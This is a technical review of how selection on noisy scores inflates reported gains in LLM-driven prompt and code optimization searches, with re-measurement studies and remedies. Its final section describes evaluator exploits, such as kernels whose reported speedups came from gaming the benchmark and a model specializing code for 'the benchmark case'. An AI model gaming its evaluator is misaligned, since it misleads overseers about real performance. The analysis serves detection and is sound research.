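An ordinary search logs only the scores used for selection, so its log doesn't show how much of the progress was luck. An experimenter can find out by also scoring the candidates on a large set of unseen cases that has no influence on the search. Hu and Tang ran such experiments, as did ZayxShawn, but they disagree about whether a stricter acceptance rule is worth having.

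In both experiments, a language model rewrote task instructions rather than programs, and the score was the share of questions that a model answered correctly when given those instructions. These loops select in the same way as a hill-climber for code, but their scores have no timing noise.

### A loop with a second set of scores

Hu and Tang mostly used small open models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The same model usually wrote the instructions and answered the questions. Each run started from a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 generations, the model received the current instruction and four questions it had got wrong, and wrote four new versions of the instruction. The loop scored these on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 questions that stayed the same throughout the run.

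The three tasks were sorting questions into 50 types by the kind of answer they seek (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). For each task, accuracy on unseen data was measured on another 600 questions. The difference in accuracy between two instructions on those 600 questions has a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points.

In one group of runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite, including the rejected ones, on the unseen questions. On TREC, 75 to 100 percent of the first rewrites were better than the one-sentence starting instructions. After the first generation, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a larger model to write the instructions hardly changed these figures.

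Hu and Tang also used these runs to test the selection formula directly. They split the unseen questions in two, picked each generation's best rewrite on the first part, and measured its lead over the average rewrite on each part. With 16 questions in the first part, the winners kept between 1 and 51 percent of their lead on the second. The formula's predictions of this share were off by an average of 6 percentage points across nine combinations of model, task and software and a range of set sizes.

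Loops that actually select on a few questions are a harder test of the formula. It assumes a fresh selection set, so it applies only to changes accepted in the first generation. There were 72 of these. With 16 questions, their selection scores overstated the real gain by an average of 9.1 points, against a predicted 9.0. But the match was poor for individual settings. For the smaller model on TREC, the overstatement was 1.9 points against a predicted 5.9, and on Banking77 it was 12.9 against 7.0. Each of those averages covers only four to six changes, so chance could explain much of the mismatch. The close overall agreement is also partly luck, because errors in opposite directions cancelled.

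### How far the final scores were from the truth

Hu and Tang then pre-registered a study, fixing the hypotheses and tests before collecting new data. They last changed the plan 13 minutes before the first of 336 runs. They took the wrong answers shown to the model from a separate pool, so that a larger selection set improved the measurements without giving the model more information.

The table shows results for greedy acceptance, averaged over eight runs per setting. The score gap is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its accuracy on unseen questions.

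| Model and task | Unseen gain, 16 questions | Score gap, 16 questions | Unseen gain, 256 questions | Score gap, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | +13.7 | 17.3 | +24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | +14.0 | 16.6 | +20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | +1.5 | 19.6 | +3.1 | 4.9 |

The final selection scores exceeded accuracy on unseen questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction in this gap was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77, where it narrowly missed the threshold. Logs can be misleading, as on Banking77 with 16 questions, where selection scores rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on unseen questions fell slightly.

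The gap grows during a run. With 16 questions, after subtracting the starting instruction's own gap, it averaged 7.6 points in the first three generations and 13.6 in the last ten. With 256 questions, it rose from zero to 1.7 points.

Better measurement led to better instructions only on TREC, where 15 of the 16 pairs of runs gained more with the larger set. On GSM8K the difference was 1.6 points with a standard error of 2.2. A larger selection set can't help much if the model rarely proposes anything worth keeping. A set of 256 questions also requires 16 times as many evaluations as a set of 16.

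### Starting from a competent instruction

Starting from a one-sentence instruction leaves room for easy gains, which most code searches exhaust early. When Hu and Tang used a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, almost all of the improvement came from the first rewrite, so they restarted the loop from an instruction that an earlier run had already improved.

With 16 questions, these loops' reported gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77. On unseen questions, accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points, neither distinguishable from zero. With 256 questions, the reported gains averaged 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the gains on unseen questions averaged 4.6 and 2.0. The averages cover eight runs per setting, but Hu and Tang decided to add the last four after seeing the first four, so they call the combined tests exploratory.

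### GEPA and MIPROv2

The same problem appears in two published tools for improving prompts. GEPA keeps a pool of candidates, as evolutionary code search does, and returns the one with the highest score on a selection set. Hu and Tang ran GEPA with a budget of 2,250 calls, each of which scores one answer. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Task | Selection questions | Candidates in the pool | Reported gain | Unseen gain |
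|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 91 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| TREC | 64 | 32 | 26.6 | 20.4 |
| TREC | 256 | 9 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 91 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| Banking77 | 64 | 32 | 11.2 | 1.3 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.8 |

The number of selection questions strongly affects the reported gains but not the real ones. With a fixed budget, a small selection set leaves enough calls to try about ten times as many candidates, and the wider search made up for the less accurate choices. In the runs with 16 questions, the selection formula underestimated the overstatement by a factor of up to 1.9. One likely reason is that the candidates in GEPA's pool have already survived selection on the same questions. These figures concern GEPA's internal scores. Its published gains come from separate test sets.

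MIPROv2 writes a fixed list of instructions at the start and then searches among them, so a larger selection set doesn't reduce the number of candidates. On TREC, it gained 11.4 points on unseen questions when it selected with 256 questions and 5.8 when it selected with 16. The larger set gave better results in all five pairs of runs. On Banking77, selection with 16 questions showed a gain of 5 points for instructions that were actually 1.6 points worse than the starting instructions.

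Together, the two tools fit the earlier calculations on splitting a fixed budget between more candidates and more accurate scores.

### A small audit set

Few teams can run 600 extra questions for every candidate. Hu and Tang tested a check that needs fewer evaluations, scoring only the starting instruction and the current one on a small set of questions that the loop has never used. With 64 questions this takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 selection questions uses to score its candidates.

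| Estimate of a run's gain | Average error | Typical size of error |
|---|---|---|
| The loop's own report | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| The loop's report after shrinkage | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 16 questions | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 64 questions | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit with 128 questions | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The figures are in percentage points, averaged over 151 runs with 16 selection questions, and "typical size" means the root-mean-square error. For a single run, 64 new questions give a much better estimate than shrinkage does, but the error of 5.7 points is still nearly as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points. Reducing the error to 2 points would take about 520 questions.

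An audit of 64 questions is also less accurate than the score reported by a loop that selects on 256 questions. That score had a typical error of 4.7 points. It has a small upward bias, while the audit is unbiased but varies more.

### Choosing among a hundred prompts

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), a preprint that has not passed peer review, covers the simpler case of a single choice from a long list. The experimenters recorded which questions were answered correctly with each of 105 to 111 prompts on three text-classification tasks. They could then simulate any number of selections by drawing prompts and questions from these records. The winner's bias grew with the number of prompts and shrank roughly with the square root of the number of questions. It was largest when the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, at 8.8 points for the best of 100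 prompts on 100 questions.

The preprint mainly claims that the full list behaves like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent candidates, because similar prompts get the same questions right. Prompts written by a language model were the least diverse, with 100 of them equivalent to about two to four independent ones. For similar prompts that people wrote or a program paraphrased, 100 were equivalent to 14 to 24. A correction that counted every prompt as independent overshot so far that it was worse than no correction, while one based on the effective number worked well. The bound given earlier, *e*√(2 ln *K*), is 3.1 standard errors for 108 candidates and 1.5 for three.

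The two results are hard to reconcile. The standard error of a score on 100 questions is at most 5 points, so the best of 3.5 independent candidates should be too high by less than 5 points, well short of 8.8. The effective number may depend on how the calculation treats real differences between prompts. Still, simulated selections reproduced the bias in an actual run of EvoPrompt, an evolutionary prompt optimizer, on all three tasks. If programs written by one model are as alike as its prompts, the same reduction in the effective number of candidates applies to a code search.

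### PACE's trials

ZayxShawn tested whether the betting test, PACE, stops a loop from keeping changes that scored well by chance. The trials used Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, mainly on GSM8K. Each loop selected changes using the same 40 questions in every round, and ZayxShawn used another 120 questions to measure the real effect of every decision.

The first kind of trial contained one known improvement. ZayxShawn gave the model an instruction that stopped it from reasoning properly, so the proposal to remove that instruction would bring a large gain. The other proposals were ordinary edits. The table shows averages over five runs. A false change is one that didn't raise accuracy on the 120 questions, and a harmful change is one that lowered it.

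| Model | Rule | Changes accepted per run | False | Harmful | Gain on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | 57 points |
| 1.5B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 57 points |
| 3B | greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | 54 points |
| 3B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 74 points |

PACE accepted the planted improvement every time and nothing else. It also used about 18 percent fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance in the 1.5B trial, because it could stop early. Its 20-point lead with the 3B model is uncertain, since the greedy runs had a standard deviation of 30 points, and ZayxShawn claims only that PACE made the results more consistent. A simpler paired test with a fixed number of questions did just as well in this trial, so the benefit came from requiring strong evidence before accepting a change.

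The second kind of trial had no planted improvement, and the model's answers varied at random between runs. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100 percent of them were false. PACE made fewer than one change per run. Under greedy acceptance, the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, the 1.5B model lost 3.1 points, but with a standard deviation of 7, and the 3B model lost nothing. The results table for this trial lists three runs per rule, although the text gives five throughout.

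The false-change rates count a change with no effect as false, so a rate of 100 percent can occur without any damage, as it did with the 3B model. Small real gains can also be labelled false. If two instructions give different results on 10 percent of the questions, the difference measured on 120 questions has a standard error of about 3 points. The number of accepted changes is more reliable evidence, and the contrast there is very large. ZayxShawn found the same pattern on a second set of maths problems and on multiple-choice science questions.

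### Stricter acceptance in Hu and Tang's runs

The pre-registered study compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules. The first was McNemar's test at the 5 percent level. The second, select-then-confirm, picked the best rewrite on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half. The third used the adoption threshold, with the average effect and spread of rewrites taken from pilot runs. The table gives the gain on unseen questions when the selection set had 16 questions, with the total number of changes accepted across all eight runs in brackets.

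| Model and task | Greedy | McNemar | Select-then-confirm | Pilot threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | +13.7 (22) | +6.3 (2) | +15.8 (10) | +12.4 (12) |
| 7B, TREC | +14.0 (19) | +1.8 (1) | +7.6 (10) | +11.5 (15) |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 (12) | 0.0 (0) | −2.3 (5) | +0.5 (8) |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | +1.5 (16) | 0.0 (0) | +1.1 (6) | −4.3 (15) |

No rule beat greedy acceptance overall. The pilot threshold ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average, with a 95 percent interval from 4.3 points below to 0.1 above. Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below, a difference that could be due to chance. McNemar's test never accepted a harmful change, but it accepted only three changes in 32 runs.

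This was surprising because the same kinds of rules had done well when Hu and Tang replayed single decisions with 16 fresh questions each. The pilot threshold beat greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision, and a McNemar test tuned on pilot data beat it by 0.68. Both accepted fewer than one rewrite in ten, and about half of the rewrites they accepted were still harmful. PACE's test gained 0.02 points per decision because it accepted almost nothing with 16 questions.

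### Why the two studies disagree

The experiments differ most in the size of the available gains. On 40 questions, ZayxShawn's planted improvement turns about 23 to 30 wrong answers into right ones, and PACE requires a lead of at least eight. On TREC, the first rewrites improved the Qwen2.5 models' own instructions by an average of 5 to 7 points, or about one question in 16. McNemar's test requires at least five wins on TREC, and PACE requires eight. With so few questions, a strict rule rejects nearly all improvements of this size, even when they are real.

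The gains on TREC also came in several steps, whereas ZayxShawn's trial had only one improvement to find. For the 1.5B and 7B models, the first generation supplied about half of the final gain or less, so a rule that stops after accepting one change would miss the rest.

Even in PACE's own trials, strictness reduced the gain once the possible improvement was no longer enormous. In another trial by ZayxShawn, a milder handicap reduced the planted gain to about 18 points. PACE gained 14 and greedy acceptance gained 18, although 17 percent of the greedy changes were harmful. In Hu and Tang's study, the gap between strict and greedy acceptance shrank when the rules had more data. Averaged over the four settings, McNemar's test ended 5.1 points below greedy acceptance with 16 questions and 1.6 points below with 64.

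Both studies reused their selection questions, so reuse alone can't explain the disagreement. But they handled the incumbent's score differently. Hu and Tang's loops stored each answer and used it for the rest of the run, so an incumbent that scored well by chance kept its high score. This may have made greedy acceptance stricter. Their greedy loop accepted about two changes per run with 16 questions, while ZayxShawn's accepted 13 to 21 in the second trial.

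A simple calculation suggests that those loops remeasured the incumbent in each round. If all the candidates and the starting instruction are equally good and the loop stores every score, candidate *t* is accepted only if its score is the highest so far, which has a probability of 1/(*t* + 1). These probabilities add up to about four acceptances in 100 rounds and six or seven in 1,000. If the loop instead remeasures the incumbent, both scores contain fresh noise, and an equally good candidate has nearly an even chance of acceptance in every round. Without lock-in, greedy acceptance has no protection against a stream of useless proposals, so an explicit test helps more.

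The studies also agree more than their conclusions suggest. Where there was little to gain, as on Banking77, McNemar's test kept the instruction unchanged and lost nothing, as PACE did. Under greedy acceptance, harmful changes were about equally common in both studies, at 28 percent of those accepted with 16 questions in Hu and Tang's study and 10 to 33 percent in the planted trials. But on TREC, the helpful changes outweighed them. The serious damage that ZayxShawn saw in the smallest model is less well supported. Hu and Tang saw a loss of 5.4 points on Banking77 in early runs, but only 0.6 in the pre-registered ones.

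In exploratory runs, Hu and Tang tried a version of the betting test with adjustable stakes, and its results depended heavily on the size of the selection set. With the 1.5B model on TREC and 16 questions, the test accepted no changes in three runs, while greedy acceptance gained 15.8 points. With 64 questions, it accepted one change per run, none of them harmful, and gained 16.0 points, compared with 17.8 for greedy acceptance. With the 7B model, it accepted only one change in three runs and ended far behind greedy acceptance.

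### Two tests on longer instructions

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. Wang, Xia and colleagues evolved skill documents, which are long instructions that guide a model through multi-step work. Their rule for accepting edits weights each question an edit breaks at least as heavily as each one it fixes. It accepts an edit only if the weighted total is positive, the wins are reliable under an exact test, and the edit breaks no more than a set share of the questions already solved. They compared this rule with greedy acceptance on five benchmarks and four models, with the same edit-writing system and budget. The strict rule had the higher final score in all 20 combinations of benchmark and model.

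If the rules were equally good and the combinations independent, the chance of twenty wins out of twenty would be about one in a million. But Wang and colleagues tuned their rule's three settings on separate data, and greedy acceptance is one of the possible settings, so their rule could adapt to each task, unlike a fixed 5 percent test. The size of the gains is also uncertain. The largest they highlight is from 34.15 to 48.78 percent on a set of maths problems. These percentages match 14 and 20 correct answers out of 41, so the improvement may be only six answers. They also report that accepted edits broke far fewer solved questions, but a rule that rejected every edit would get a perfect score on that measure.

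Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, kept greedy acceptance and studied when to stop the loop. Each round, their method starts a new bet that new proposals no longer improve on the current document by at least 1 point on average. The loop stops when any bet reaches 20 times its starting wealth, and the method returns the document that was current before that bet began. On SearchQA, a set of trivia questions, the loop stopped after round 4 of 40 and returned the document from round 1. That document answered 82.4 percent of unseen questions correctly, compared with 82.0 percent for the full run, and stopping early used 92 percent less computing. The lack of measurable benefit from the 36 extra rounds fits Hu and Tang's results with the newer model, but not those with the older ones on TREC, where later rounds mattered.

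### What remains untested for timing noise

Hu and Tang say they have not examined code, and ZayxShawn makes no claim beyond prompts. Most of the error in Hu and Tang's scores was test-sample error. There was some rerun noise on GSM8K, where server load changed up to 9.8 percent of the answers between runs, but scoring the final instructions again moved a run's gain by only 0.7 points on average.

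A code search that stores the incumbent's time has the kind of lock-in that may have protected Hu and Tang's loops. If the search times the incumbent again, it resembles ZayxShawn's second trial, where useless changes continued under greedy acceptance. No experiment here compares the two policies on programs.

The proposed edits may also differ in how often they do harm. Most rewrites of an instruction made it worse, often by many points. Edits to a program may more often leave its speed unchanged, and accepting one of those because of a lucky measurement does little harm. Experiments on instructions can't establish the proportions of harmful, neutral and helpful edits in a code search.

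A single question can change a score on 16 questions by only 6 points, but an interruption can add any amount to a run time. If an interruption occurs while the incumbent is being timed again, almost any candidate will beat it. Noise can also depend on a candidate's quality. In *Feedback Over Form*, weaker pipelines varied more between runs than stronger ones.

On the other hand, a search that times programs can always gather more evidence by rerunning them. Strict rules should therefore do less harm in timing than they did on TREC, provided they can make use of the extra runs. PACE with its published stake often can't use them, because it needs a candidate that wins more than 63 percent of comparisons. With 3 percent noise in each timing, it would usually reject any improvement smaller than about 1.4 percent, however many comparisons the search ran. The search could lower that threshold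 by averaging several timings for each comparison or using a smaller stake.

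## What happened when the winners of working systems were measured again

Several teams have remeasured programs that a search had selected. Most of the scores fell, by a few percent to more than a quarter, but luck in the original scores explains only part of the drop.

### Evolved scaffolds against a majority vote

The most detailed example uses the AIME mathematics competition, on which Lange and colleagues had tested ShinkaEvolve. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve's published scaffold with scaffolds from two other searches. One was ADAS, an earlier system that also evolves scaffolds. The other was random sampling, which kept the best-scoring of 50 scaffolds that a language model wrote, each from the same prompt.

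Each scaffold could call GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, up to ten times per question. The searches selected their winners using three runs of the 30 questions from the 2024 competition. Gideoni and colleagues then tested the winners on the 2025 questions and compared them with majority voting, a hand-made scaffold that sends the model the same question five or ten times and returns the most common answer.

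The winners of all three searches scored more than 10 percentage points lower on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 questions. Majority voting dropped only about 5 points. Nobody had selected it for its 2024 score, so its drop roughly measures how much harder the 2025 questions were. On those questions, every evolved scaffold did worse than majority voting.

### Ten more evaluations

Gideoni and colleagues then evaluated the scaffolds ten times. The winners scored lower on the same 2024 questions, so rerun noise had inflated their original scores.

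In the original scores, random sampling had looked like the best of the three searches. When its scaffold and ShinkaEvolve's were measured again, there was no clear difference between them. A run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49 percent chance of beating a run of random sampling's. With only ten evaluations of each, that figure has a standard error of roughly 15 percentage points, so either scaffold could still be modestly better.

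They estimate that a search would have to run each question more than 60 times to bring the standard deviation of a scaffold's accuracy down to 0.5 points. The standard deviation falls with the square root of the number of runs, so it would be about 2.2 points with three runs and 1.2 with ten. If all 50 randomly sampled scaffolds were equally good, the best three-run score would be too high by about 5 points (2.25 × 2.2). Adding 5 points for the harder questions gives a total drop of about 10 points, close to the actual drop.

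This is only a rough check. Gideoni and colleagues measured the noise for majority voting with five votes, and other scaffolds may be more or less noisy. Real differences between the scaffolds would also reduce the part due to luck.

Evaluating one scaffold typically costs $1 to $10. Running every question 60 times, which is 20 times as many runs, would raise that to $20 to $200 per scaffold, or $1,000 to $10,000 for a search of 50 scaffolds. For the final report alone, Gideoni and colleagues recommend a 95 percent confidence interval and at least 300 question evaluations, which here means running all 30 questions ten times. Even ten runs would leave the test-sample error unchanged.

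### Re-scoring the best candidates

With 50 scaffolds, an evaluation cascade that runs the question set three times on each and ten more times on the top ten takes 250 runs, compared with 500 for running it ten times on every scaffold. This agrees with Gideoni and colleagues' estimate that re-scoring only the top fifth halves the cost.

With re-scoring, random sampling found a scaffold that beat all those the searches had selected without re-scoring, and its advantage carried over to the 2025 questions. But the scaffold did only about as well as majority voting with ten votes, which uses as many calls as the evolved scaffolds were allowed.

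To choose among candidates, Gideoni and colleagues introduced a measure called the probability of dominance. It extends the probability of improvement, a measure from reinforcement learning that gives the chance that one run of A beats one run of B. (The 49 percent figure above is an example.) The probability of dominance is the chance that one run of a scaffold beats one run of every other candidate:

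*P* = (1/*N*^*M*) Σ *S*(*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*_M)

There are *M* scaffolds with *N* scores each, and the sum covers every way of taking one score from each. *S* is 1 if the first scaffold's score is the highest and 0 if another's is higher, and tied scaffolds share the win. Ten scaffolds with ten scores each have ten billion combinations, so in practice the calculation uses a random sample.

The comparisons are meant to prevent a few very high scores from deciding the result. In an example from Gideoni and colleagues, one scaffold always scores 20 percent, while another scores 12 percent nine times out of ten and 100 percent the other time. The second has the higher average, at 20.8 percent, but loses 90 percent of its comparisons with the first.

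With more than two candidates, however, the measure can favor erratic scaffolds, as in this made-up example:

| Scaffold | Scores in two runs | Average | Probability of dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 60 | 55 | 50% |
| B | 55, 55 | 55 | 25% |
| C | 40, 57 | 48.5 | 25% |

A and B have the same average, but A is twice as likely to come first. C is as likely to come first as B, although C's average is 6.5 points lower. Comparing averages is better for someone who wants as many correct answers as possible. Gideoni and colleagues used the new measure together with re-scoring, so their result doesn't show whether the measure itself helped.

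### Tasks that needed no re-scoring

Gideoni and colleagues saw no need for a cascade on ALE-Bench Lite, a set of ten difficult optimization problems, because scores vary little between evaluations. Each search generated 50 programs per problem. Random sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten problems, as did a variant that shows the model a few randomly chosen earlier programs that ran successfully.

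They also compared the searches on nine mathematical problems with exact scores, such as circle packing. Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of them, and the variant did so on six. Since the simple methods were also competitive when scores were exact, noise may not be the only reason ShinkaEvolve did no better than random sampling on AIME.

Even when scores are exact, chance affects a comparison between two systems because each search produces different programs. ShinkaEvolve found its best known circle packing result in all three runs when its prompt included expert hints about the problem, but in only one of three when the prompt gave little guidance. Detecting this kind of luck requires repeating the whole search, because rescoring the winning packing gives the same score. In the main comparison, Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve once per problem, because running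 all three methods once cost more than $70 per problem.

Test-sample error is still possible on ALE-Bench Lite. Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked for it in *Organon* by selecting programs on 50 public cases and scoring the winners on private ones. Their agent, Organon, rewrites its own search procedure as it works. It had the highest private score on all ten problems, and its average was 20.5 percent above the next-best system's. On two of their other tasks, it led by only 0.14 and 0.0045 percent, and Ahmed and colleagues caution that readers must consider the variability of the scores when interpreting such small margins.

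### Pipelines that no search had selected

A lower score on re-measurement doesn't prove that selection inflated the first one. Scores in *Feedback Over Form* dropped by 5 to 7 percent, but three of the four configurations compared were built by hand. The table shows how many of 164 programming problems each configuration solved, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Configuration | Single run | Five-run average | Drop |
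|---|---|---|---|
| 3B model alone | 82 | 76.6 | 5.4 |
| 1.5B model writes, 3B model repairs | 101 | 93.6 | 7.4 |
| 3B model writes and repairs | 99 | 94.0 | 5.0 |
| Winner of the evolutionary search | 106 | 98.2 | 7.8 |

Each of the four single-run scores is between 1.5 and 2.5 standard deviations above the five-run average. Four independent runs would almost never all score that high by chance. Perhaps someone picked the single runs for their high scores, or something changed before the later tests. The evolved winner's score fell by about 2 problems more than the other three did on average, which is less than the usual variation between runs.

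The winner's score during the search gives a better measure of its luck. It solved 21 of 25 problems then, or 84 percent. In its first run on all 164 problems it solved 65 percent, and over five runs it averaged 60 percent. The experimenters had balanced the samples of 25 for difficulty, so easier problems probably don't explain most of the 24-point drop from 84 to 60 percent. The reported fall of 5 to 7 percent leaves out most of that drop because it compares two measurements made after the search had chosen its winner.

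### A reference score that was too high

In an early attempt to evolve their travel-planning harness, Tian and colleagues accepted a version after one lucky evaluation and used its score as the reference for later candidates. The search then rejected eight candidates in a row.

Tian and colleagues left this search out of their main results. They also changed the procedure so that, after accepting an edit, it runs the harness four more times and uses the average as the next reference.

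The new measurements also show how much the accepted scores were inflated. With a 4B model, three accepted versions scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when the search chose them, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when measured again. The three versions accepted in a search with a 9B model went from 0.380, 0.379 and 0.374 to 0.377, 0.366 and 0.390, with no change on average. All these scores are averages of four runs.

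The 9B search also included an accidental test of the noise. Three of its rejected edits added a tool that the agent never called, so they should have made almost no difference. All three scored above the reference, by 0.012 to 0.030. In two of the three rounds, the version with the unused tool also scored higher than the one the search kept, so a rule that took the highest score would have selected the unused tool.

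The searches did accept some edits that had no effect. The 4B search accepted one change that enabled a self-check whose prompt file didn't exist, and a search on web-navigation tasks accepted three edits that never ran. Tian and colleagues now require evidence that an edit's code has run at least once before they judge its score.

A reference score can also become outdated. Late in the 4B search, Tian and colleagues increased the amount of text the model could handle at once, and the same harness's score fell from 0.305 to 0.269. The final harness scored 0.292, which was an improvement but would have looked like a decline if compared with the old score of 0.305.

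The gains from these searches held up on 72 tasks that the searches had not used. The 4B model's score rose from 0.164 to 0.297 and the 9B model's from 0.323 to 0.442. The before and after scores were measured on different nights, which can shift scores by up to 0.05, but both gains were more than twice that.

Tian and colleagues cite a July 2026 study by Yike Wang and colleagues, "Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents", as showing that harness evolution overfits when the search and the final report use the same benchmark. They also cite it for asking whether evolving a harness works better than spending the same budget on extra search while solving each task, but they didn't make that comparison themselves. On AIME, majority voting, a simple way to spend extra calls on each question, beat the scaffolds that the searches had selected without re-scoring.

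### Kernels timed again

Ahmed and colleagues published two speedups for each of Organon's four GPU kernels. One is the best recorded during the search, and the other comes from a final test run through Modal, a cloud computing service.

| Kernel | Speedup during search | Speedup in final test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 3.29 | 3.34 | +2% |
| LayerNorm | 19.35 | 18.70 | −3% |
| ConvDiv | 5.93 | 5.58 | −6% |
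| ConvMax | 3.20 | 2.29 | −28% |

Lucky timings could explain the smaller drops, but so could a difference in hardware or in the baseline's timing. The ConvMax drop was large enough to change which system won on that kernel. EvoX, a rival system, won in the final test with a speedup of 2.75, but Organon would have appeared to win if Ahmed and colleagues had reported the speedup from Organon's own search.

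Readers can see this only because both the score from the search and the final score were published. If a report gives only one, readers can't work out how much the score changed.

During the ConvDiv search, the agent found that timings varied by about 5 percent either way and began ranking programs by the average of repeated measurements. Ahmed and colleagues link this change to a rise in the speedup from 3.29 to 5.93. That 80 percent rise is far larger than the noise, so correcting the ranking is unlikely to explain most of it. Ahmed and colleagues caution that a single run can't show which of the agent's changes caused later progress. The agent used repeated measurements on five of 21 tasks, and ConvMax was not one of them.

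Another large drop had little to do with luck. In *EvoEngineer*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) retested kernels published by the AI CUDA Engineer, an earlier Sakana AI system. The median speedup was 0.82, compared with the reported 1.13, and the number of tasks with any speedup fell from 63 to 22. Guo and colleagues attribute the original figures to evaluator exploits. The two tests used different scripts, so the size of the drop does not exactly measure the exploits' effect.

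### Programs that a search threw away

Measuring a winner again can show that its score was too high, but finding out whether the search discarded a better program requires measuring the losers again.

In their search for faster GPU kernels, Guo and colleagues timed each valid kernel over 100 runs, but they warn that one noisy measurement could still make the search discard a better kernel. They don't estimate how often this happens.

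Some of the eight candidates that Tian and colleagues' early search rejected may have been real improvements that couldn't beat the inflated reference. But their later search with the 9B model used fresh reference scores and still rejected seven of ten candidates. Three of the seven had added the unused tools, and the other four scored 0.018 to 0.033 below the reference. A long run of rejections therefore doesn't prove that a search discarded real improvements.

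A cascade can recover an underrated program only if the program's first score was high enough for it to be measured again. If the true accuracies of the 50 AIME scaffolds varied as much as the noise in a three-run score, the truly best scaffold would miss the top ten, and so never be re-scored, about one time in six.

Measuring a random sample of the rejected programs would show how often a search discards a program better than the incumbent. If one of 20 sampled programs were clearly better, the best estimate for 200 rejected programs would be ten, but with such a small sample the true number could plausibly be anywhere from one to about 50.

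A search can restore a discarded program only if it has kept a copy. Organon keeps records of all its candidates, including those it has removed from the population. On one ALE-Bench problem, a faulty survival rule kept the five weakest programs instead of the strongest. The agent found and fixed the error, which brought back a discarded program, and the final winner descended from that program. Although a bug caused the loss in this case, the same records would let a search bring back a program discarded because of one unlucky score.

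## Telling a lucky program from one that exploits its evaluator

More timing runs would have corrected some of the inflated scores in the re-evaluations, but they would not have exposed the exploits that Guo and colleagues blamed for the AI CUDA Engineer's lost speedups. The remedy for a false win depends on its cause, which is easiest to find by checking what makes the win disappear. A win from lucky timing fades when the same program runs again. A win from fitting a small test suite survives reruns but fades on new cases. A win from exploiting the evaluator survives reruns, and it also survives new cases unless they happen to fall outside the flaw. Otherwise, it lasts until someone fixes the flaw.

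| | Lucky timing | Fit to a small suite | Evaluator exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun on the same cases | Fades | Survives | Survives |
| Run on new cases | Fades | Fades | Survives unless the new cases avoid the flaw |
| Typical size | About 8 percent for the best of 200 equal variants with 3 percent noise | 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and 1 to 5 with 256, in Hu and Tang's study | Not limited by the noise; from 1.7 times to over 1,000 times in the cases below |
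| Growth with a longer search | Very slow | Slow if only chance is at work; up to the square root of the number of comparisons if the search adapts to the cases | A sudden jump, which later programs inherit |
| Remedy | Repeat the timing and report only fresh readings | Use more cases and a held-out set | Repair the evaluator and check the program's descendants |

Small false gains can have any of these causes, so the way a gain grows during the search is often a better clue than its size. When variants are equally fast, trying 2,000 instead of 200 increases the best one's apparent gain from luck by only about a quarter. An exploit's gain appears in a single step. If one candidate in a thousand contains an exploit, a search has an 18 percent chance of finding one within 200 candidates and an 86 percent chance within 2,000. The search will usually keep it, because few legitimate edits can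 match its score.

A program that scores well because of a lucky memory layout can look like one that exploits its evaluator. Its advantage persists across reruns of the same build, and often on new inputs, but disappears when a rebuild moves the code. Tests on new cases should therefore include a rebuild with a different link order.

### Goodhart's law and the question of intent

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" (2018) distinguishes several ways this happens. In the regressional form, the measure equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest measured value also favors a large error. The winner's curse is an example, whether the error comes from timing or from the choice of test cases. In the adversarial form, an agent with its own goal learns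 what raises the measure, then raises it in ways that harm the original goal.

An evaluator exploit resembles the adversarial form, but it can arise without an adversary. The program has no aims, and a hill-climber only compares two numbers, so it would keep a random edit that happened to exploit a flaw in the evaluator. The language model that writes the edits is a harder case because it may state an aim. Gallego's search prompted the model to describe each change briefly and explain why it should help. Before one winning kernel, the model wrote that it would "Specialize the d=2 fast path (the benchmark case)". Another kernel ran at a third of its original speed in a mode the search never tested, and the model's reasoning over ten rounds never mentioned that mode.

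"Deliberate" is most useful here if it means only that the model's text names a feature of the benchmark and its code acts on that feature. Anyone can check this in the log. Such a match doesn't establish an intention to deceive, since the plan appears openly in the model's text, and programmers often speed up the case they expect to be most common. The absence of a stated plan doesn't rule out intent either. Under Gallego's grading rules, the model's statements are supporting evidence, neither necessary nor sufficient, and each grade is based on the code and the measurements.

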